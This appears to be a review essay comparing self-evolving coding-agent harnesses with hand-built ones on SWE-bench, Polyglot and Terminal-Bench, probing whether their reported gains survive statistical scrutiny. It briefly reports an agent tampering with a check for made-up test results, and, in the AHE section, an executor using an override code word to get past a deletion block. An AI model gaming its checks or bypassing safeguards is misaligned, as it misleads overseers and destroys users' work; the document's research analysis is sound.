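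The bottom row shows the result without the archive. When the system kept only the latest working agent, one bad edit made every later edit harder, and the Polyglot score didn't improve. In the full SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the final agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a search that accepted only improvements would have discarded that lineage.

### How far the edits carried over

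The agent that Zhang and colleagues evolved on SWE-bench using Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved the scores of other models, so its edits did not only exploit the habits of that one model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 19.0% with the original harness to 59.5% with the evolved one, a larger gain than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and o3-mini rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. The original harness seems to have limited Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored no higher in it than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

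On Polyglot, by contrast, the agent that evolved with o3-mini raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%, a gain of three of the 225 exercises for each model. Zhang and colleagues count these gains as evidence that the improvements generalise, but differences this small could easily be luck. Both Claude models started above the score that o3-mini reached after 80 iterations, so perhaps the search mostly fixed a poor fit between o3-mini and the original harness.

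The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the 30.7% of the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. An agent evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in other programming languages as one evolved on all of them. Better editing tools would explain most of this pattern, because they help with any code and matter more in large projects than in single-file exercises.

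### Does a good score predict good descendants?

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on an assumption that appears plainly in Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by the company that developed it with the University of British Columbia. The assumption is that an agent that gets better at coding tasks has also become better at improving itself, because editing an agent is a coding task. (The same account describes an agent tampering with a check for made-up test results, so a higher score isn't always an improvement in the first place.)

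Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested whether an agent's benchmark score predicts how well its descendants will do. Using finished searches, they compared each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. For the Self-Improving Coding Agent, the correlation was 0.44 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.27 on Polyglot. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, it was 0.29 and 0.38. A good score therefore predicts good descendants only weakly, accounting for between 7% and 20% of the variation. Some of the weakness is bound to come from noise, since a score on a few dozen tasks is a poor measure of an agent's ability.

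Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges an agent by its whole family. Biologists call an ancestor and all its descendants a clade, a term that Julian Huxley used, and the quantity of interest is the clade's metaproductivity:

$$\text{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right]$$

C(a) is the clade of agent a at the end of the search, U is an agent's success rate, and the expectation is over the ways the search might go. Nobody can know this value in advance, so the system estimates it as the share of tests the clade has passed so far. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 4 of 10 each, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its two children pass 6 and 7. A's clade has passed 14 of 30 tests and B's has passed 17 of 30, so the system is more likely to continue from B, even though A itself scored higher.

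The program chooses a parent by Thompson sampling. It draws a random success rate for each clade from a distribution fitted to the clade's passes and failures, then picks the agent whose clade has the highest draw. This gives agents with few tests a reasonable chance of being chosen. The program also runs tests one at a time and moves on to other agents when one keeps failing, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine gives every working agent the same first 60 tests.

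The clade estimate had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with the best descendant's score, after the researchers removed the test results that would have leaked the answer. Those correlations are weighted toward agents with more tests. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench correlation was 0.51, only slightly higher than the older methods' 0.44 and 0.41. Part of the advantage may come from having more data, since a clade has more test results than a single agent.

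The system's name refers to a theorem that a program with access to the exact metaproductivity of every clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel Machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's performance counts, that tests are repeatable and unaffected by earlier events, that proofs use none of the budget, and that every self-edit uses exactly one unit of it. The original problem was hard because the machine had only one life and its thinking used up resources, and these assumptions remove both difficulties. The theorem also concerns the exact value, while the real system uses an average of past scores, so it gives no guarantee about how well the Huxley-Gödel Machine will work.

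All three methods started from the same agent and could use up to 800 tests. GPT-5 wrote the edits and GPT-5 mini attempted the SWE-bench tasks. The starting agent solved 40.0% of 60 tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine raised this to 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine to 53.3% and the Self-Improving Coding Agent to 50.0%, though the last began to hit repeated errors after 360 tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved only two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine, but its saving in computation is more convincing. It used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 2,385.

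### More evidence for each edit

In the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, each edit responds to a single failed attempt. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search but changes what the agent reads before it edits. Sometimes the agent still reads one failure, and sometimes it reads its own attempts at two different tasks and looks for a weakness common to both. It may also read how an agent from another branch handled the same task and try to adopt what worked. The archive already holds these attempts, so the comparisons need no extra tests.

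The reasoning is the same as in ordinary debugging. If a failure could come from any of six parts of the harness and only one is faulty, a guess is right one time in six. If a second failure has the same cause and involves only three of those parts, a guess is right one time in three. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this in a simplified model, provided the comparison is sound. Comparing two failures with unrelated causes would point the agent to the wrong part.

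They ran both systems with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, and gave each of them 200 tests and 24 edits:

| Tasks | Start | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

The two systems differ by three tasks on SWE-bench and by much more on Polyglot. Both new kinds of comparison contributed to the Polyglot difference, as the score fell to 79.7% without the comparison between tasks and to 74.6% without the comparison between branches. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could run few repeated searches, so how much these results vary is unknown. The Polyglot run took 40 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors and the SWE-bench run took 96 hours, about the same as the Huxley-Gödel Machine needed.

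The frozen Polyglot agent also did better on subsets of two other benchmarks, scoring 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro, up from 16.7%, and 55.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, up from 41.7%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent fell to 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro and gained less than two points on SWE-bench Multilingual. The two searches had the same starting point and budget, and both raised the Polyglot score by more than 25 points, but only one produced an agent that was clearly better on the other benchmarks.

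### Cheaper ways to choose an edit

Testing accounts for most of the cost of these searches. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) introduces SIFT, which reduces this cost by using a model to read the code of two agents and predict which is better. SIFT compares each new agent with up to ten strong ones. Ten comparisons cost 44 cents, while testing one agent on 50 Polyglot exercises with o3-mini costs about $6.

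SIFT turns the results into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating players from their wins and losses. Each agent has a strength θ, and the chance that the judge prefers agent i to agent j is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}$$

The program finds the strengths that best fit all the comparisons. It then chooses parents by their rank with the judge, their rank on the benchmark and how often it has used them. It can build on a promising agent before that agent's tests have finished.

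With o3-mini, SIFT raised the score on all 225 Polyglot exercises from 14.2% to 35.1%, and three repeats ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. Without the judge it reached 29.8%, close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7%. Fu and colleagues give SIFT's cost as $150 for 30 edits in one place and $87 for 20 in another. The $22,000 cost of the Darwin Gödel Machine is for SWE-bench, so it isn't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues say testing one agent on 60 Polyglot exercises costs about $5, so 80 such tests would have cost about $400, plus the edits.

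With a smaller Qwen model, SIFT's score rose from 20.0% to between 31.1% and 32.0% for about $34. Fu and colleagues compare this with 30.5% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but the two scores probably cover different tasks. No whole number of successes out of 225 rounds to 30.5%, but 18 out of 59 does, and the subset used in earlier studies has 59 distinct exercises.

Their Terminal-Bench experiment is more interesting, because it shows a search choosing the wrong agent. The starting agent solved 14 of the 50 tasks in the search set. The highest scorer in the search solved 19, which looks like a gain of 10 points. Fu and colleagues then ran the selected agents three times on all 89 tasks:

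| Agent | Search set | Average of three full runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 of 50 | 29.2% |
| Highest score in the search | 19 of 50 | 28.1% |
| The judge's first choice | 18 of 50 | 36.7% |

The highest-scoring agent's apparent gain had vanished. Its main addition, a procedure for checking and revising its work, was off by default and so probably never ran. Its new shell tool was described as remembering earlier commands but started afresh each time. The judge found both faults by reading the code. It preferred an agent whose shell did persist between commands, and which also had time limits and shorter outputs.

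The judge, GPT-5.4, was a stronger model than GPT-5 mini, which attempted the tasks, so part of SIFT's gain comes from GPT-5.4's knowledge of good agent design. With GPT-5 as judge, the best agent found reached 34.5%, though the judge didn't rank it first.

In most of these systems, people wrote the outer loop, which stays fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its editor but can't change how it chooses parents or what it keeps. Hyperagents, a system from March 2026, makes the improvement procedure itself editable. To show that such a procedure gets better over time, researchers would need the swap test described earlier.

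### How weak the starting agents were

On SWE-bench Verified, the gains were largest for the agents that started lowest:

| System | Model attempting the tasks | Start | End | Gain in points | Gain as a share of initial failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 53% | 36 | 43% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30 | 38% |
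| Huxley-Gödel Machine, 60 tasks | GPT-5 mini | 40.0% | 56.7% | 17 | 28% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, all 500 | GPT-5 mini | 53.2% | 61.4% | 8 | 18% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, 60 tasks | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% | 78.3% | 10 | 32% |

Some of this is arithmetic, because an agent at 68% has fewer tasks left to solve. The last column adjusts for that, and the pattern there is less regular. The rows also differ in their tasks, models and budgets, so the table can't establish a trend.

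The 2025 scores are now mainly of historical interest. The Mendel Gödel Machine's starting agent scored higher before any evolution than either 2025 system did at the end, though on a different selection of tasks. A developer who kept a simple harness and waited for better models would have beaten those scores without any search.

A high starting score with one model doesn't show that a harness suits others. In Liu and colleagues' starting harness, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 45.0% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, far fewer than the much smaller Qwen model. With the evolved harness, it solved 75.0%. The starting harness evidently suited DeepSeek-V4-Pro badly, so a large part of the 30-point gain may come from correcting that mismatch.

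These experiments establish that an agent can find and repair faults in its own code and solve many more tasks as a result. The rise from 20% to 50% is too large to be luck, and similar gains have appeared with several models. But a before-and-after comparison can't show an advantage over a strong fixed agent, because the only fixed agent it includes is the one the search was meant to repair.

The studies include a few comparisons with hand-built agents. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, solved 102 (51.0%) of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 200 SWE-bench tasks, while the evolved agent, which cost $22,000 to produce, solved 100. Both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent was compared with SWE-agent, another hand-built system, on the 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that its search had not used. With both running on GPT-5 mini, the evolved agent solved 40.1% and SWE-agent 39.6%,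 a difference of one task.

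## Evolved harnesses against hand-built ones

A fixed agent can be very simple and still hard to beat. mini-SWE-agent is a shell loop of about 100 lines of Python, plus a little more code to connect it to a model and a test environment. It solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified in July 2025, according to SWE-bench's news list. Its project page now reports over 74% with Gemini 3 Pro. The harness is still a simple shell loop, so most of the improvement probably came from newer models.

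*LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same agent, using GPT-5 mini, solves 59.8% of the 500 tasks at four cents per task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's evolved agent solved 61.4% with the same model. The evolved agent therefore solved eight more tasks than a harness that a programmer could read in ten minutes, and a different reasoning setting could account for a gap that small.

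### Why newer models catch up with older evolved agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved agent is further behind, at 50.0%, because it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A newer model can make line edits with ordinary shell commands and often checks its work without a reminder, so it benefits less from the editing tool and checks that the search added to make up for the older model's weaknesses.

A better harness also can't overcome the limits of the model inside it. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) calls this the backbone capability bound. In its experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview rewrote its own harness for text-based games. Its progress rose by 15 to 39 points in four environments of moderate difficulty but not at all in NetHack, which was too hard for the model. A newer model raises the bound for every harness, including the simplest. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual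 Evolution without Forgetting?* (Zhao, Zhang and Li, 2026), a later version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 82% of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks in mini-SWE-agent before any evolution began.

Developers can move an evolved harness to a newer model, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's harness helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet a great deal. But developers then have to compare it again, this time with a good simple harness running the same newer model.

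### Meta-Harness

Two systems from 2026 compete with strong hand-built harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier searches gave the proposer too little information. They gave it a score, a summary or a few recent versions, totaling between 100 and 30,000 tokens per step. But testing one harness can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, and a failure may appear many steps after its cause.

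Meta-Harness keeps every candidate's source code, scores and traces in a folder. The proposer is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6. It searches the folders with ordinary shell commands, decides what went wrong and writes a new harness as a Python program. If the program runs, the executor uses it to attempt the search set, and the results go into a new folder. The proposer can build on any earlier version. In the Terminal-Bench search, it read a median of 82 files per round, about as much source code as traces.

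The traces seem to matter a lot. On text classification, the median candidate scored 34.6% when the proposer had only code and scores, 34.9% when it also had written summaries, and 50.0% with the full traces. The harness that Lee and colleagues selected averaged 48.6% on the test sets of three datasets, compared with 40.9% for ACE, a hand-designed system that builds up notes in its prompt. The selected harness led ACE by 16 points on the dataset about criminal charges and trailed it by 2 on the chemistry dataset.

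For Terminal-Bench, the search began from two hand-built harnesses, Terminus 2 and the stronger Terminus-KIRA. The proposer's first two candidates combined bug fixes with a new prompt that told the executor to clean up after itself, and both scored lower than Terminus-KIRA. In the third round, the proposer attributed the lower scores to the prompt, because executors had deleted files they still needed. It then tried the fixes without the new prompt, but that candidate still scored slightly lower than Terminus-KIRA. Three more candidates also failed to beat it.

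In the seventh round, it left the control code unchanged and added a step before the model's first turn. A shell command lists the working folder, the installed programming languages and package managers, and the available memory, and the harness adds this list to the first prompt. Models otherwise use two to four turns to gather this information. The edit added about 80 lines to Terminus-KIRA and was the best candidate in the search.

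Lee and colleagues present the log as an example of causal reasoning, but the drops in score that prompted the diagnosis were small. The logged scores match 58 successes in 90 attempts for Terminus-KIRA, then 53, 52 and 57 for the first three candidates. (The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the search probably scored candidates on repeated attempts at some of them.) A drop of five or six successes could easily be chance. The traces, which the proposer had also read, are better evidence for the diagnosis, and another team also found executors deleting their own finished work during its search.

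### Searching on the benchmark itself

With Opus 4.6, the winning harness solved 76.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, it solved 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for Goose, the best hand-built agent listed for that model. The figures for the hand-built agents come from the public leaderboard.

Capy (75.3%) and ForgeCode (81.8%), both hand-built, scored higher than Terminus-KIRA with Opus 4.6, though Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce ForgeCode's score from its public code. The choice of model affected scores far more than the search did. Terminus-KIRA scored 33.7% with Haiku 4.5 and 41 points more with Opus 4.6, while the evolved harness improved on Terminus-KIRA by 1.7 points with Opus and 3.9 with Haiku.

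Lee and colleagues searched for harnesses on the same benchmark they used to report these scores. They say this is standard practice on Terminal-Bench, where developers of hand-built harnesses also tune repeatedly against the tasks. They also say that splitting such a small benchmark would have weakened the search. They checked for leaked task details by reading the evolved code and running automatic pattern searches for task-specific text.

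Those checks would catch a hard-coded answer or a rule for one named task, but not an edit that suits the benchmark as a whole. For example, the environment snapshot lists the contents of `/app`, the folder where many Terminal-Bench tasks have their files. This is reasonable and names no task, but it would help less on a computer where the files are elsewhere. The checks also can't remove selection bias, though the hand-built harnesses have some too, since their developers also kept whatever scored well.

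### Agentic Harness Engineering

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, start from a different problem: after several edits at once, nobody can tell which one helped. Their system, AHE, divides the harness into separate files for prompts, tools, long-term memory, middleware (code that runs between the model's steps) and three other kinds of component. Each edit is a separate commit, a recorded change that the program can undo. A round goes as follows:

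1. The executor attempts all 89 tasks twice.
2. From the second round on, a program compares the results with what the editing agent predicted for its last edits, and reverses edits that failed.
3. The trace debugger, an agent that explores the traces as a set of files, writes a report on each task with the cause of its success or failure, and an overview of all the reports.
4. The editing agent reads these and changes the harness. For every edit it records the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks the edit should fix and the tasks it might break.

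GPT-5.4 filled all three roles. The editing agent could not alter the grader, the model or the model's reasoning settings, so it couldn't raise the score by making the grading easier or making the model reason more.

One edit was meant to stop the executor from deleting finished work. In an image-rendering task, the executor produced a correct file in both attempts, checked it, and then deleted it while tidying up. A prompt instruction not to destroy finished work had not prevented this. The editing agent therefore changed the shell tool to record the output files after a successful final check and block commands that would delete them. Both attempts passed in the next round. However, a special code word could override the block, and in a web-server task the executor used it to delete a page it had just put online. A later edit closed this loophole.

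AHE's pass@1 score rose from 69.7% to 77.0% over ten rounds, though it fell from 75.8% to 73.0% just before the peak. Codex, OpenAI's hand-built coding agent, scored 71.9%. AHE's advantage came from the 55 medium tasks, where it scored 88.2% and Codex scored 80.0%. On the 30 hard tasks, AHE scored 53.3% and Codex scored 56.7%. About a third of the editing agent's predicted fixes happened, roughly five times the rate of random guesses, but it predicted only 5 of 45 regressions.

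The shell-only starting harness already outperformed two of the three hand-built harnesses in the comparison, Terminus 2 (62.9%) and OpenCode (47.2%). As with mini-SWE-agent, a recent model needed very little scaffolding.

AHE also drew on human engineering. During the first round, a research agent spends up to an hour on the web finding out how the leading Terminal-Bench agents work. It is told to look for their exact prompts, code and settings, and for the measured effect of each technique. The editing agent receives the findings as a reference document. AHE can therefore copy from the kind of hand-built harness it competes with, so Wang and colleagues switched off the research agent in their matched-budget retest.

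Lin and colleagues then froze the harness and tested it on another benchmark and with other models. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved two more of the 500 tasks than the starting harness (75.6% against 75.2%) and used 12% fewer tokens. With models from three other companies, it raised Terminal-Bench scores by 5.1 to 10.1 points. The edits evidently help more than one model, but those gains were measured on the same 89 tasks that guided the search.

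### Tools written during a task

Live-SWE-agent does no searching in advance. Xia and colleagues took mini-SWE-agent and changed only the messages it sends to the model. In the first prompt, they tell the model that it may write its own tools as scripts, and that these need only be useful for the current task. After every command, they include a short reminder to review its work and consider whether a new tool would help.

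With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent wrote about three tools per task. Many were ordinary editors and search scripts. Such an editor can warn the model when the text to replace isn't in the file, whereas the standard command `sed` reports success and changes nothing. Other tools were specific to one problem, such as a reader for files in MARC, a format for library records.

The agent discards its tools when the task ends. By the definition used here, it is therefore a fixed agent with a prompt that encourages tool-writing, even though Xia and colleagues call it self-evolving. They suggest saving useful tools for later tasks as future work. The comparison with plain mini-SWE-agent on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks is still useful, because each row uses the same model on both sides:

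| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8%, $0.04 per task | 63.0%, $0.05 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0%, $0.28 | 68.4%, $0.27 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6%, $0.56 | 75.4%, $0.68 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2%, $0.46 | 77.4%, $0.48 | 16 |

Xia and colleagues also compared Live-SWE-agent with SWE-agent, a hand-built agent of nearly 7,000 lines of code with its own viewing and editing tools. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% and SWE-agent solved 43.6%.

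A smaller experiment tested the parts separately on 50 tasks. Plain mini-SWE-agent solved 62%, the version with only the new first prompt 64%, and the full version 76%. The repeated reminder seems to account for most of the gain, but nobody tested a reminder to reflect that doesn't mention tools, so some of the gain may come from reflection alone. The 14-point gain on these 50 tasks is nearly three times the 4.8 points the same model gained on all 500.

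Weak models can do much worse with this freedom. On the same 50 tasks, GPT-5 nano fell from 44% to 14% because it didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

### How much the margins mean

The leads over hand-built harnesses look smaller when converted into tasks:

| Comparison | Scores | Lead in points | Lead in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness and Terminus-KIRA, Opus 4.6 | 76.4% and 74.7% | 1.7 | 1.5 of 89 |
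| Meta-Harness and Goose, Haiku 4.5 | 37.6% and 35.5% | 2.1 | 1.9 of 89 |
| AHE and Codex | 77.0% and 71.9% | 5.1 | 4.5 of 89 |
| Live-SWE-agent and SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.8% and 43.6% | 2.2 | 16 of 731 |

Lee and colleagues give no error bars for Terminal-Bench, but a rough calculation shows how much luck could contribute. Suppose an agent always solves or always fails 69 of the 89 tasks and has an even chance on the other 20. The standard deviation of its score on one run is

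$$\frac{\sqrt{20 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}}{89} \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 points. The difference between two such agents then has a standard deviation of 3.6 points, or 1.6 points if each score is an average of five runs. Meta-Harness's leads of 1.7 and 2.1 points are about that size, so they are weak evidence that its harness is better even on these tasks. For other tasks the uncertainty is greater, and by the earlier sample-size calculation, 89 tasks can reliably reveal only a difference of about 13 points.

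The evidence for AHE is stronger. Its rise from 69.7% to 77.0% means 13 more successes in 178 attempts. Under the same assumptions, a score from two attempts per task has a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If ten versions were equally good, the highest score among them would be about 2.7 points too high. Subtracting 2.7 points leaves more than half of the 7.3-point gain over the starting harness, but only about half of the 5.1-point lead over Codex. Lin and colleagues also ran only one search, and the 77.0% matches the score that led them to select the eighth round's harness. Scoring that harness again would have been an easy way to check the result.

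The results for Live-SWE-agent come from many more tasks, and nobody used these scores to pick the best of several versions. If it and mini-SWE-agent got different results on 75 of the 500 tasks (15%), the difference in their totals would have a standard deviation of √75, or about 9 tasks, from luck alone. A lead of 16 tasks could then just about be chance, while a lead of 24 probably isn't. All four models gained, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although the models attempted the same tasks and so aren't fully independent tests. The lead over SWE-agent is less certain because it comes from a single comparison.

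### Search costs and human work

Automatic search is attractive partly because it may save developers time. Lee and colleagues say that a Meta-Harness search takes a few hours. On Terminal-Bench, the proposer also drew on notes from an earlier search, so the total search time was longer than a single run. AHE's ten rounds took about 32 hours and 1,780 task attempts. If each attempt used as many tokens as on SWE-bench Verified, the executor alone used 0.8 to 0.9 billion tokens. The trace debugger and the editing agent added to that total.

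None of the three studies measured how long developers spent on the hand-built harnesses, so nobody can calculate the hours saved. The evolved systems also depend on earlier human work. People wrote Terminus-KIRA before Meta-Harness added its 80 lines, and they also wrote the framework, instructions and safety limits that AHE works within.

The saving would be larger if developers had to retune the harness for every new model. Lin and colleagues argue that they do, because a harness tuned for one model often works less well with another. Rerunning AHE would take another day or so of computing and little human attention. A team that uses mini-SWE-agent has much less to retune, and Live-SWE-agent's extra prompts cost at most 12 cents per task.

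## Experiments that give both sides the same budget

AHE beat Codex on Terminal-Bench after a long search, but Codex got no extra attempts. Wang and colleagues gave both sides the same number of attempts and the same test results. On Terminal-Bench, a fixed agent that tried again did at least as well as one with an evolved harness. On unfamiliar games, agents that could edit their harness while playing did much better than agents that couldn't.

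### Four ways to spend five attempts

The Terminal-Bench experiments used version 2.1, which repairs 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method started from the same minimal agent and could attempt each task five times:

- Parallel sampling. The fixed agent makes five independent attempts and submits one of them.
- Sequential refinement. The fixed agent makes five attempts in a row, and reads a summary of the last attempt before it starts the next.
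- Harness evolution. AHE attempts every task once in each of five rounds, and between rounds the proposer edits one harness that all the tasks share.
- Per-task harness editing, which Wang and colleagues call harness scaling. After each attempt at a task, the proposer edits a separate harness for that task alone.

The same model served as executor and proposer. Leaving the proposer's tokens out of the budget slightly favours the methods that edit harnesses.

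### Without test results

In the first set of experiments, where no method had access to test results, the model chose which of its five parallel attempts to submit. Sequential refinement and per-task editing submitted the last attempt, and harness evolution used the harness from the last round.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged agent, one attempt | 69.9% | 75.3% | 59.4% | 68.2% |
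| Parallel sampling | 74.7% | 79.2% | 62.9% | 72.3% |
| Sequential refinement | 73.0% | 73.0% | 61.8% | 69.3% |
| Harness evolution | 71.4% | 69.7% | 61.3% | 67.4% |
| Per-task harness editing | 76.0% | 78.1% | 61.2% | 71.8% |

Each score is an average of two runs. If chance decides 20 of the 89 tasks, as in the earlier calculation for Terminal-Bench, the difference between two figures in the last column has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Harness evolution's average is 0.8 points below the unchanged agent's, a gap small enough to be chance. Parallel sampling's lead of 4.1 points over the unchanged agent is nearly three standard deviations, and parallel sampling improved the score with all three models.

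Harness evolution had its worst result with GPT-5.4, whose score fell by 5.6 points, or about five tasks. Without test results, the proposer has to infer which attempts failed and why. If it mistakes a failed attempt for a success, it may write the error into the harness, where it affects every task.

An evolved harness and the unchanged agent each need only one attempt on every future task, while parallel sampling needs five. The unchanged agent scored as well as the evolved one here, without any search.

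### With test results

In the second set, every method received the benchmark's test results after each attempt. Harness evolution averaged 69.7% pass@1, compared with 67.6% for the unchanged agent and 82.0% for parallel sampling.

Most of the 12-point gap between harness evolution (69.7%) and parallel sampling (82.0%) comes from parallel sampling's four extra attempts and its perfect way of choosing among them. Parallel sampling uses the tests to pick its answer, so its pass@1 is really a pass@5, and Wang and colleagues give the same figure for both. Harness evolution's 69.7% is the success rate of its best harness in a single attempt.

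Comparing pass@5 on both sides is more informative:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 84.8% | 87.1% | 74.1% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 90.4% | 93.3% | 77.6% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 83.2% | 89.3% | 64.6% | 79.0% |
| Per-task harness editing | 89.9% | 88.8% | 78.2% | 85.6% |

Harness evolution is now only 3 points behind parallel sampling, and almost all of that gap comes from GPT-5.4 mini. With GPT-5.4, harness evolution is 2 points ahead. At least with the two stronger models, five attempts with five versions of a harness solved about as many tasks as five attempts with one version. If the edits had made the agent better, the later versions should have solved tasks that repeated attempts with one version did not.

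None of these pass@5 scores would carry over to ordinary use, where there are no hidden tests to pick the right repair. They only measure whether a search that already uses the tests benefits more from them than a fixed agent could.

Sequential refinement did best, because a fixed agent can learn a lot from its last attempt and the test results. Per-task harness editing came close, apparently because many of the edits recorded what had gone wrong in the previous attempt. In one task, the agent had to build CompCert, a C compiler, and lost time by first installing the wrong version of Coq, a tool that CompCert needs. The proposer added the right version number, a longer time limit and the correct order of the build steps to the prompt, and the third attempt passed. Sequential refinement can pass on the same information in its summary without changing the harness.

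The proposer made more general edits to the shared harness. It usually began with rules in the prompt, such as one to produce a first version of the output early. When the rules stopped helping, it added control code, such as a check that stops the agent from finishing while a required file is missing. Wang and colleagues consider these edits sensible, but the same group of hard tasks kept failing.

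### Ten rounds, and tasks the search never saw

AHE's own study ran for ten rounds with two attempts per task, so five rounds with one attempt could be too few. Wang and colleagues doubled the budget to ten attempts with Claude Opus 4.6. Without test results, the extra attempts helped hardly any of the methods: parallel sampling scored 73.6% and harness evolution 71.9%. With test results, per-task editing had the highest pass@10 at 94.4%, about one task ahead of sequential refinement at 93.1%. Harness evolution reached 86.5%, still below parallel sampling's 88.7%.

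Ten rounds raised the shared harness's pass@1 from 68.5% to 73.6%. This gain of about 5 points is not far below the 7 that AHE's developers reported with GPT-5.4. But the harness was scored on the same tasks used in the search, so the gain could come from edits that suit those particular tasks or from luck in choosing the best version.

Wang and colleagues therefore ran separate searches and tested the chosen harnesses on their 34 held-out tasks. After five rounds, the score rose from 63.3% to 64.5% with Opus 4.6, stayed at 72.1% with GPT-5.4, and fell from 54.4% to 53.0% with GPT-5.4 mini. The average across the three models was 63.2% before and after. Each score covers two runs, so the rise and the fall each amount to about one success in 68 attempts. After ten rounds with Opus 4.6, the held-out score was 63.0%.

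They read this as severe overfitting, but the five-round results only weakly support that. The gain on the tasks used in the search was only about 2 points, so there was little gain to lose on new tasks. The ten-round results fit the explanation better, because scores rose 5 points on the search tasks in one experiment and did not rise on unseen tasks in the other. The test was also too small to rule out a gain of a few points, and the searches had 45 tasks to learn from instead of 89.

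Terminal-Bench may be a poor benchmark for measuring gains from a better harness. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shell and a short prompt are enough for most tasks these models can solve, and that the remaining failures come from the limits of the model. This is consistent with the strong results of simple shell agents on SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues also mention that companies may have trained their models for Terminal-Bench, which would leave even less for a harness to improve.

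### Games with unfamiliar rules

They then looked for tasks where a harness might matter more, and chose ARC-AGI-3 and a set of computer games from a benchmark called EdgeBench. On ARC-AGI-3, an agent's score on a level is

$$\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{a_{\text{human}}}{a_{\text{agent}}}\right)^2\right)$$

where a is the number of actions that people or the agent need. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more in a game's score.

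Wang and colleagues started with VISTA, a strong hand-built harness for visual games. VISTA normally lets the agent keep two files of notes during a game. They turned the notes off for the fixed version. A third version let the agent edit its whole harness: the notes, written skills, tools, and hooks, which are rules that run automatically after certain events. Each agent could take up to 2,000 actions in each of the 25 public games.

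| Harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| The model developer's own coding agent, fixed | 44.3 | 4.6 |
| VISTA without notes, fixed | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| VISTA with notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| VISTA with a fully editable harness | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Full editing raised the score by about 80% with both models. With Opus 4.8, it beat the fixed version of VISTA in 19 games, tied in 2 and lost in 4. With GPT-5.6 Terra, it won in 18 and lost in 6. If full editing made no difference, a split as uneven as 19 to 4 would occur about three times in a thousand, so this gain is much better established than any result on Terminal-Bench.

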